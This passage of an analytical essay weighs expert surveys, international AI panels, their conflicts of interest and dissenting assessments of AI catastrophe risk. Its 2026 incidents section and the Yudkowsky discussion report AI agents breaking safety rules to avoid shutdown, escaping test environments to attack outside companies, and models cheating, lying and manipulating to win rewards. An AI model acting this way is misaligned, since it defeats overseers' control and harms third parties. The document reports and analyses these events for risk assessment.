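A reader also cannot combine the 18 figures into one, because the risks overlap. If each risk had a 10% chance of turning catastrophic and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But a single AI-assisted attack could count under several headings, in which case the total might be little more than the largest single figure. Saeri and colleagues warned that they had not measured the combined probability.

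### Did recruiting risk specialists shape the result?

Saeri and colleagues reported that 269 of their 272 participants had at least two years' professional experience working on AI risk. Of the 227 who named a type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies. Among those who gave a region, 79% lived in Europe or North America.

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The researchers acknowledged that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

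The effect could be large. Suppose that a fifth of all AI experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 30% and the rest put it at 2%. The average across all experts is 7.6%. If the worried fifth are four times as likely to work on AI risk and answer surveys about it, they will make up half of the sample, and its average will be 16% even though nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind.

The participant table can't show whether people who work on a risk were worried before they began or became worried because of what they learned. On Anderson's scale of expertise, they are the people a lay reader should trust most. Climate scientists are more worried about warming than physicists in other fields are, but few people would correct for that by polling more physicists.

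Experts were asked to rate only the risks they knew about. This kept out uninformed guesses, but people may think their own subject is especially dangerous. Some groups were also small. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, so the estimated 12% chance of catastrophe from it, even with pragmatic efforts, is based on few opinions.

When all of the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, their answers varied widely. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 27% picked. Unsafe reliance on AI ranked eighth among these choices and twentieth in the severity ratings. So the experts agreed more that AI is risky than on which risk deserves the most attention.

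### What happens when researchers ask other people?

One way to test for a recruitment effect is to look at experts who did not enter the field to study its dangers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues, conducted in late 2023 by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. Of the people they contacted, 2,778 responded, or about 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

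The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk compared experts with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well at predicting shorter-term events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

| Study | Who answered | What they were asked about | Typical answer |
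|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at leading AI venues | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no date | 5% (median) |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | AI risk specialists | A catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss | 21.5% (mean) |

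The definitions differ too much to read the last row as a forecast of extinction, or the gap between the rows as a measure of recruitment bias. The tournament is a fairer comparison because both groups answered the same question. The experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters', so the choice of people clearly matters. Saeri and colleagues defended their estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that allows a true figure of 2% where they reported 20%.

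The AI Impacts result still weakens the idea that worry about extinction is confined to people who study it for a living. Most of the researchers surveyed earn their living by making AI work better, which if anything gives them a reason to play the danger down. However, some non-respondents may have thought the questions silly, and their absence would push the figure up.

Answers also changed with the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Aaron Scher's figure of about 10% for the median researcher matches the answer to the second question. Many respondents had probably never settled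 on a number before taking the survey.

The same problem affects forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. The AI Impacts respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. A claim that experts expect human-level AI by a certain year therefore depends on how the question defined it. Even an early date would not mean that catastrophe is near, since most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

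### What divides the experts

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists in the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

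After weeks of reading and discussion, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Both looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

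The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to severe harms to humanity, including but not limited to extinction, in the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fast AI would transform the world and whether people would have time to respond.

A newer study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), reached a similar conclusion from existing interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which covers science and technology. The researchers used several AI language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

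Koçak and colleagues found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The opposing guests disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and he thinks people can recover from failures along the way. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligent system would mean writing extremely complex software and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, and he thinks a single failure could be final.

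Other disputes about AI have different causes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether displaced workers will recover without government help and about how much disruption is acceptable. Evidence might settle the first question but not the second. In debates about AI companions, guests disagreed about what counts as a real human connection.

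Koçak and colleagues also compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except pairs from the same speaker. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. On jobs, only 37% did, because optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things. The disagreement about existential risk is therefore unlikely to be just a misunderstanding.

The podcast's host chose the guests, so they do not represent AI experts in general. About three quarters of the conclusions also depended on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the language models inferred, so the models might have given some guests better arguments than they had. Still, the adversarial collaboration, which used a very different method, also found that the dispute was mainly about mechanisms and forecasts.

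An average of expert opinion is less useful than it looks when experts are sharply divided. If half of a panel says 20% and the other half says 0.1%, the average is about 10%, which nobody on the panel believes. A lay reader would learn more by asking each side which step in the other side's causal story fails, and what they expect to observe in the next few years if they are right.

### How the two international reports were made

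After hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023, the British government set up the *International AI Safety Report* and asked Bengio to chair it. As Chris Wright did for his climate report, the government chose someone whose views were already public. Earlier that year, Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

The rest of the process was much more open than Wright's. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and the writers had final say over the content. Some contributors, including Narayanan and Kapoor, reject the more alarming views of the future. Where experts disagreed about loss of control, Bengio and colleagues described the range of opinion rather than giving a single estimate.

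The General Assembly created the UN panel in 2025, and member states appointed its 40 members from a shortlist drawn up by the Secretary-General. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report at the start of July, in time for a conference of governments. Four months is longer than Wright's five authors had, but it is very short for 40 people writing about topics from cyberattacks to child safety. The panel plans a fuller report next year.

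Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the UN's AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, the UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules on conflicts of interest and report preparation. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the process well but was also a party to it.

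The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes reviewers' comments on its reports and the authors' replies. Neither AI report has a public record like this, so outsiders can't tell which objections the authors received or why they rejected them.

The two reports also share a leader, since Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with journalist Maria Ressa. Another panel member, Aleksandra Korolova, co-wrote the Delphi study, which has 188 authors. Some overlap is inevitable in a small field, but it means the two reports and the Delphi study don't count as three separate confirmations.

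### Is the UN panel independent?

A week after the panel published its report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown its independence from industry or governments. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the panel named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and did not publish declarations of its members' interests. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came from a technology fortune.

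Tucker and colleagues complained that readers could not check whether anyone had captured the panel, though they said this was not evidence that anyone had. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency puts each member's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

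Some of the members' interests are public anyway. Besides Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, the panel includes Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page identifies Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he started to develop safer AI. A reassuring report would benefit Barral's and Tadesse's employers, while an alarming one could help LawZero attract donations.

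Before governments set up the panel, some outside groups asked for stricter rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended that the main committee have no members with direct ties to industry or government, though working groups might include up to three people with industry ties. Campaigners in the Global Digital Justice Forum wanted to exclude industry-backed members and consult companies separately, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design for UN AI scientific panel*. Under rules like these, the panel could still have drawn on Barral and Tadesse's knowledge without giving them a say in its conclusions.

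In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to the article's title, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the investigation. Omidyar Network had announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure by The Guardian. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, quoted that disclosure in an article about The Guardian's own funding from Omidyar. The disclosure did not include the size of the investment.

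This is a real conflict of interest, but it is hard to say which way it would bias the panel. Tobacco companies wanted reviewers to find passive smoking harmless. An investor in Anthropic might want governments to think that AI is safe enough to adopt everywhere, or that it is so dangerous that only a few careful companies should build it. A reader who doesn't know the direction of the bias can't correct for it, so the best she can do is rely less on the panel's judgments and more on evidence she can trace.

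Critics disagree about which way the report leans. Tucker and colleagues thought it emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk at the expense of the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argued that the panel took for granted that spreading AI around the world would be beneficial, although it would make countries more dependent on the companies whose power worried the panel. Both criticisms could be right, since a report can focus on the dangers of future systems and still overstate the benefits of present ones.

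The most useful criticism, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the panel smoothed over differences among scientists, even though its mandate is to document where they agree and where they don't. The only exception was a note that no member need endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to explain how it reaches conclusions and to publish minority positions, as the radiation committee did in 1980.

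One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and she and her colleagues disclosed this. They also want to separate the panel from its secretariat. The secretariat is in a UN office with its own policy agenda, even though governments had been unwilling to put it there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Who produces the evidence?

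An independent panel can still be biased by its sources. The UN panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel itself relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them.

This is a bigger problem for some claims than for others. A company has an obvious reason to announce a record score on a test. Reporting that its own model deceived its testers is closer to a statement against interest, although it may also help the company look responsible. The biggest concern is tests that a developer ran and never mentioned.

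The panel reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, which matches work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR says that AI companies have not paid it for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. An evaluator in this position could lose access to the next model if it publishes bad news, even though it has no fee to lose.

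The mathematics test FrontierMath shows how a financial tie can stay hidden. The research organisation Epoch AI launched it in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, far ahead of earlier systems. Readers of that announcement had no way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, because Epoch disclosed this only afterwards. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known either. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in 2025, it scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove cheating, because the public model was different from the one OpenAI had tested and had less computing power.

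Government testers don't depend on the companies, but they do depend on politicians. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". A month later, in *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House directed it to check whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and directed its parent agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The White House can therefore influence which dangers the centre looks for, even if it never alters a test result.

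The department also has power over the companies whose models its centre tests. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, then reversed the decision after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues described this as executive discretion with no statutory process. A company in that position has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the government, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a favourable assessment reflects the model itself or the company's relationship with the government. The centre could reduce this doubt by publishing its methods and results in enough detail for other laboratories to repeat the tests.

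### Does anyone profit from alarm?

Some critics think the fear of AI comes from vested interests. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, accused large technology companies of promoting the fear of extinction to win regulations that would burden their smaller competitors. LeCun made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His case is hard to reconcile with the accusation, because he gave up a position at one of the companies that would supposedly benefit. But it shows only that some of the alarm is independent of the companies, which could still be exploiting other people's sincere fear.

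Another version of the charge concerns philanthropists. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, considers AI risk a priority and has funded both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, two of the main sources of figures on expert opinion. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

OpenAI has complained about such funding too. NBC News reported in 2025 that the company had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI then complained to NBC that the story's author was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. One of the groups mentioned in the story helps to fund Tarbell. The complaint gave readers a reason to look for bias in the story, but it didn't show that the report of legal threats was false.

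Many of these researchers probably believed in the danger before anyone paid them, but that doesn't rule out the kind of selection Holman and Bruner described. If most of the money for studying AI catastrophe comes from donors who fear one, researchers who doubt the danger will find it harder to build a career on arguing that view.

Funding could explain some of the gap between risk specialists and everyone else. It explains the AI Impacts result much less well, since few of the thousands of researchers who answered depend on donors like Open Philanthropy. Nobody appears to have done an AI equivalent of Barnes and Bero's study of passive smoking. Until someone does, we can't say how strongly funding predicts an expert's view of AI risk, in either direction.

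### What the 2026 incidents change

Much of the evidence about expert opinion is already out of date. AI Impacts conducted its survey in 2023, Saeri and colleagues finished their study in November 2025, and Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. By mid-2026, the United Nations panel was reporting growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions. In laboratory experiments, some had broken safety rules to avoid being shut down.

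TVW mentioned the later reports of frontier models hacking into real companies during tests. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the outside world, and nobody had asked the companies' permission.

These incidents are strong evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because people who think the danger is small might also have expected some accidents. Suppose a reader thinks incidents like these had a 60% chance of happening by 2026 if loss of control is a serious danger, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so if she had put the chance of serious danger at 5%, she should raise it to about 9.5%. Someone who had thought such incidents almost impossible without serious danger should raise their estimate much more.

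The details of incidents matter more than their number. If an agent breaks into another company's computers because a badly designed test rewards it, this shows that the agent can carry out an attack and that its safeguards failed, but not that it would resist people who tried to stop it. Investigators need the agents' full records to tell these kinds of behavior apart, and the developers usually hold those records.

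Any new assessment has to account for these events. Experts who expect countermeasures to keep pace with AI should explain why they failed in tests run by people who were looking for problems. Those who think a catastrophe is near should explain what would have to change for people to be unable to contain a similar incident.

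## How do dissenting assessments of AI risk measure up?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have given one of the fullest explanations of why countermeasures might keep pace with AI. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they dispute the idea that AI is becoming a superintelligence that people will struggle to control. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

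### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument with the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work inside them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and customers there demand proof of safety.

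They also distinguished intelligence from power. A clever system can do damage only through the access people give it. A system that badly misread its instructions would probably fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. Engineers already limit what software can access, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs, and these controls don't depend on giving the AI the right goals.

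This argument is persuasive about hospitals and banks, but less so about AI developers, who can run a new model in their own laboratories without waiting for customers. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, AI companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Monitoring therefore failed where the essay's argument depends on it. But none of the breakouts became a catastrophe, which fits the essay's view that people can recover from failures.

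Narayanan and Kapoor have answered their critics unusually well. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI" (roughly, a system that can do everything people can), and that AI would not be normal if this happened soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals. They still disagree, mainly about how soon such systems will arrive and how quickly people will give them important work.

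The essay made a few testable predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In an experiment published the following month, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid participants for correct quiz answers while a language model or a human persuader tried to sway them. The model was better than the humans at talking participants into wrong answers, which cost them money. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no special training, so the result is evidence against the prediction but does not refute it.

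Both men built their reputations in academic computer science at Princeton University. They don't sell AI systems, but they have named their newsletter after the essay's thesis and planned a book on it, so changing their minds would be awkward. No journal peer-reviewed the essay.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun disputes that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. These systems generate text one word, or part of a word, at a time. LeCun argues that they lack a model of the physical world, and so cannot plan by predicting the effects of their actions. He calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through sight as the largest language models were trained on. Critics reply that most of this visual data is repetitive. LeCun thinks that learning from the data depends on this repetition.

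He has also offered a mathematical argument. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e, the chance of an error in each token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has almost none. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. If it corrects 99 errors out of 100, e effectively falls to 0.01%, and the longer answer has a 90% chance of being correct. Newer models do check and revise their work, so this argument has become much weaker.

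One of LeCun's predictions has failed. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023 language models were correctly answering questions about situations like this. LeCun can reply that describing what happens to the object is not the same as understanding it, but then it is unclear what a model would have to do to prove him wrong. It is also unclear whether he would still call a system a language model after developers have trained it on images, given it tools and taught it by trial and error.

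LeCun is a professor at New York University. He left Meta after announcing in late 2025 that he would start a company to develop the alternative he recommends. The company gives him a financial reason to think his rivals' approach will fail. His main statement of the case is a 2022 position paper on OpenReview, a website where other researchers can comment. His teams have also published refereed papers, but these test his alternative rather than the limits of language models.

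Even if LeCun is right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, AI could still be dangerous. He expects a different design to reach that level eventually, and believes engineers can build it to obey fixed constraints. A reader who accepts his view of language models but not his confidence in those constraints should expect the danger later, perhaps from machines that nobody has yet tested.

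### Marcus and Naam on the pace of progress

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, disputes how much graphs of AI progress show. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he criticised METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The measure defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and counts a system as capable of tasks it completes half the time. Few employers would accept that failure rate, and success at software may not carry over to messier work.

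The reliability objection can make a large difference. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which a system is equally likely to fail in any minute of a task. Under this model, a system that completes ten-hour tasks half the time has a 0.5^(t/10) chance of completing a task of t hours. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

That gap would close, however, if the trend continued. Going from nine minutes to ten hours takes about six doublings, which would take about two years if each took four months, or three and a half years if each took seven. High reliability also matters less to an attacker, human or machine, who can try again. Three independent attempts with a 50% chance each give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, though the failures might alert the defenders.

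Marcus was still sceptical in September 2026, when, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, this would undermine an important step in many forecasts of catastrophe, in which AI speeds up AI research and each generation builds a better one sooner.

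Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects the opposite, predicting much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). This is one of the few disagreements that evidence could soon narrow. But outsiders will need results from the same set of research tasks over time, and the companies decide which results to publish.

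Marcus's record is mixed. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was "hitting a wall", but AI advanced greatly in the following years. In 2024 he correctly predicted that OpenAI would not release an impressive GPT-5 that year and that nobody would find a reliable cure for fabricated answers. He also has a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will manage most of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027.

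Marcus makes part of his living from writing critically about AI companies, and Naam invests in clean energy. They make these arguments in public essays, not refereed papers. Neither argument is really about whether AI is dangerous. Like Bengio, Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he has asked the US Senate to regulate AI, partly because he thinks unreliable systems are unsafe.

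### Yudkowsky and Soares on why the danger is greater

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the mainstream badly understates the risk. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that any superintelligence built with something like current methods would kill everyone.

The argument has four main steps. Developers don't write an AI's goals but train a vast network until it behaves well, so nobody knows what it will pursue in new circumstances. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception. A superintelligence with strange goals would use the Earth's energy and materials in ways that left no room for people. It could also defeat any resistance. Finally, engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence to learn from it.

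Some evidence supports the first step. Christiano reports that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He also argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

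The later steps are harder to support. The philosopher William MacAskill objects that evolution is a poor analogy, because developers can examine their models, test them at intermediate stages and change the training. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on weak systems may reveal little about a system strong enough to escape. They may be right, but then reassuring tests could hardly ever count against their view, so this reply cannot justify near-certainty by itself.

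Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover is roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes they will do better. His agreement that the danger is high is stronger evidence than that of Aaron Scher, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, because Christiano has argued with Yudkowsky in public for years. But he and Yudkowsky have long belonged to the same small research community, so they may still be wrong for the same reason.

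Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he speaks only for himself. The foundation oversees the company whose methods he criticises, which makes the criticism awkward for him. But his research centre works on a theoretical alternative to those methods and could benefit from concern about them.

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. The institute depends on donations from people who share their fears, though both men held these views long before they wrote the book. They chose a commercial publisher rather than an academic one with formal peer review, and they answer many objections in a long online supplement.

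The book gives no date for the catastrophe, so its main claim can't be tested until a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky's older forecasts have a mixed record. In about 1999, when he was around 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. He has since disowned his early views. In 2021 he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave it 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by about two to one, which is modest evidence.

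| Dissenters | Claim they dispute | Interests | Review | Answers to critics | Predictions that have come due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI is becoming an uncontrollable superintelligence | Academic reputations, newsletter and planned book | Essay, not refereed by a journal | Detailed, with a joint statement | Early evidence against one on persuasion |
| LeCun | Language models lead to human-level intelligence | Founded a company developing a rival approach | Position paper open to comments | Frequent, but hard to test | One about physical common sense failed |
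| Marcus and Naam | AI progress is rapid and general | Marcus writes for a living; Naam invests in clean energy | Public essays | Marcus replies often | Mixed for Marcus; too early for Naam |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The danger is serious but uncertain | Lead a nonprofit that warns of the danger | Commercial book | Long online supplement | One on mathematics did well; one on nanotechnology failed |

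### Who has forecast AI progress well?

Most forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on several other tests. The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk has often reassured people, so it matters that they were less accurate on these questions than the AI experts, who were more worried about extinction.

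The forecasters on the other side overestimated the speed of progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI takes over most AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings it later kills nearly everyone. In February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that ratio held, an event they had predicted for the end of 2027 would happen around mid-2029.

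The forecasters graded themselves, but their assessment is more credible because they admitted that their forecast was too fast. The result doesn't support their opponents' view very well either, since 65% of the pace of an extremely fast scenario is still fast. When forecasters give a date and a number, as both of these groups did, readers can at least see how far off they were and in which direction.

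It would be natural to trust whoever has the best record on AI progress to say how dangerous AI is. But a catastrophe requires more than capability. One simple way to divide the question is

P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(hostile | capable) × P(uncontained | capable and hostile).

"Capable" means that AI becomes able to overpower people by some date, "hostile" means that it would try, and "uncontained" means that people fail to stop it. Suppose an optimist gives these steps probabilities of 50%, 8% and 3%, and a pessimist gives them 50%, 80% and 50%. Multiplied together, these come to 0.12% and 20%, which match the median answers of the sceptical and worried groups in the institute's adversarial collaboration. If both then learn that capable AI is certain, their totals double to 0.24% and 40%, and the pessimist's is still more than 160 times the optimist's.

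These inputs are invented, and real forecasters may also disagree about the first step. But the example shows why years of accurate capability forecasts can do little to settle the main dispute. The institute found no clear relationship between its forecasters' early accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities still helps with planning, because there is less time to build defences if capabilities arrive early. Forecasts of the other two steps would need different tests, such as whether agents resist correction outside the laboratory and how quickly people contain them when they do.

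### When officials dismiss the danger

Officials have also rejected warnings about AI, often without giving anything a reader could assess. On 29 September 2026, President Trump told an audience, "We do not surrender to fears about what technologies will do to us" (Huo, 2026, *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*). A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised AI leaders' warnings of existential risk as alarmist and unhelpful (The Straits Times, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*).

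An unhelpful warning can still be true. Calling a warning alarmist means claiming that it exaggerates, but readers can't check that claim unless the speaker gives a lower estimate or identifies a mistake. Calling it a hoax is a stronger accusation because it implies that somebody knows the warning is false, so it requires evidence of deceit, such as the Monsanto emails. If an official offers neither kind of support, readers learn the government's position but almost nothing about AI.

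Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, at least gave a reason for opposing a broad slowdown. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that other countries would continue to advance the technology. People can examine that claim by asking whether rivals would sign an agreement and whether inspectors could verify it. But his argument is about policy, and a race with China would not make AI any safer if it could escape human control.

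### The report from the president's science advisers

Kupor is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

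The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, or until about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement, though its work can be extended. Officials said it would rely mainly on the industry to manage risks, so it began with an answer to the question of who should manage them, which a risk assessment might inform.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force decided to commission a separate report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The council is to evaluate cybersecurity, biosecurity, "model control and accountability" and other concerns, according to NDTV, which relayed the White House's account of the meeting. That account included no deadline for the council's report, and the 120-day deadline applies to the task force's own report.

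#### Who sits on the council

Trump re-established PCAST by executive order in January 2025 and named its first 13 members in March 2026. The order (Federal Register, 2025) allows up to 24 members and requires those from outside government to have "diverse perspectives and expertise". They receive travel expenses but no pay.

Nearly all of the 13 appointees to the panel come from business. FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. The investors are Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam and David Friedberg, while Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies. John Martinis, a Nobel laureate in physics, is the only academic, and he also co-founded a quantum computing company.

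R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* traces the advisors' connections with AI. Nvidia made nearly 90% of its $216 billion in annual revenue from data centres and AI. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Oracle has a five-year agreement with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion, and DeWitte's company has a deal to supply Meta's data centres with nuclear power. Martinis and Friedberg have weaker links to AI, but most of the others would lose money if governments slowed the construction of AI systems.

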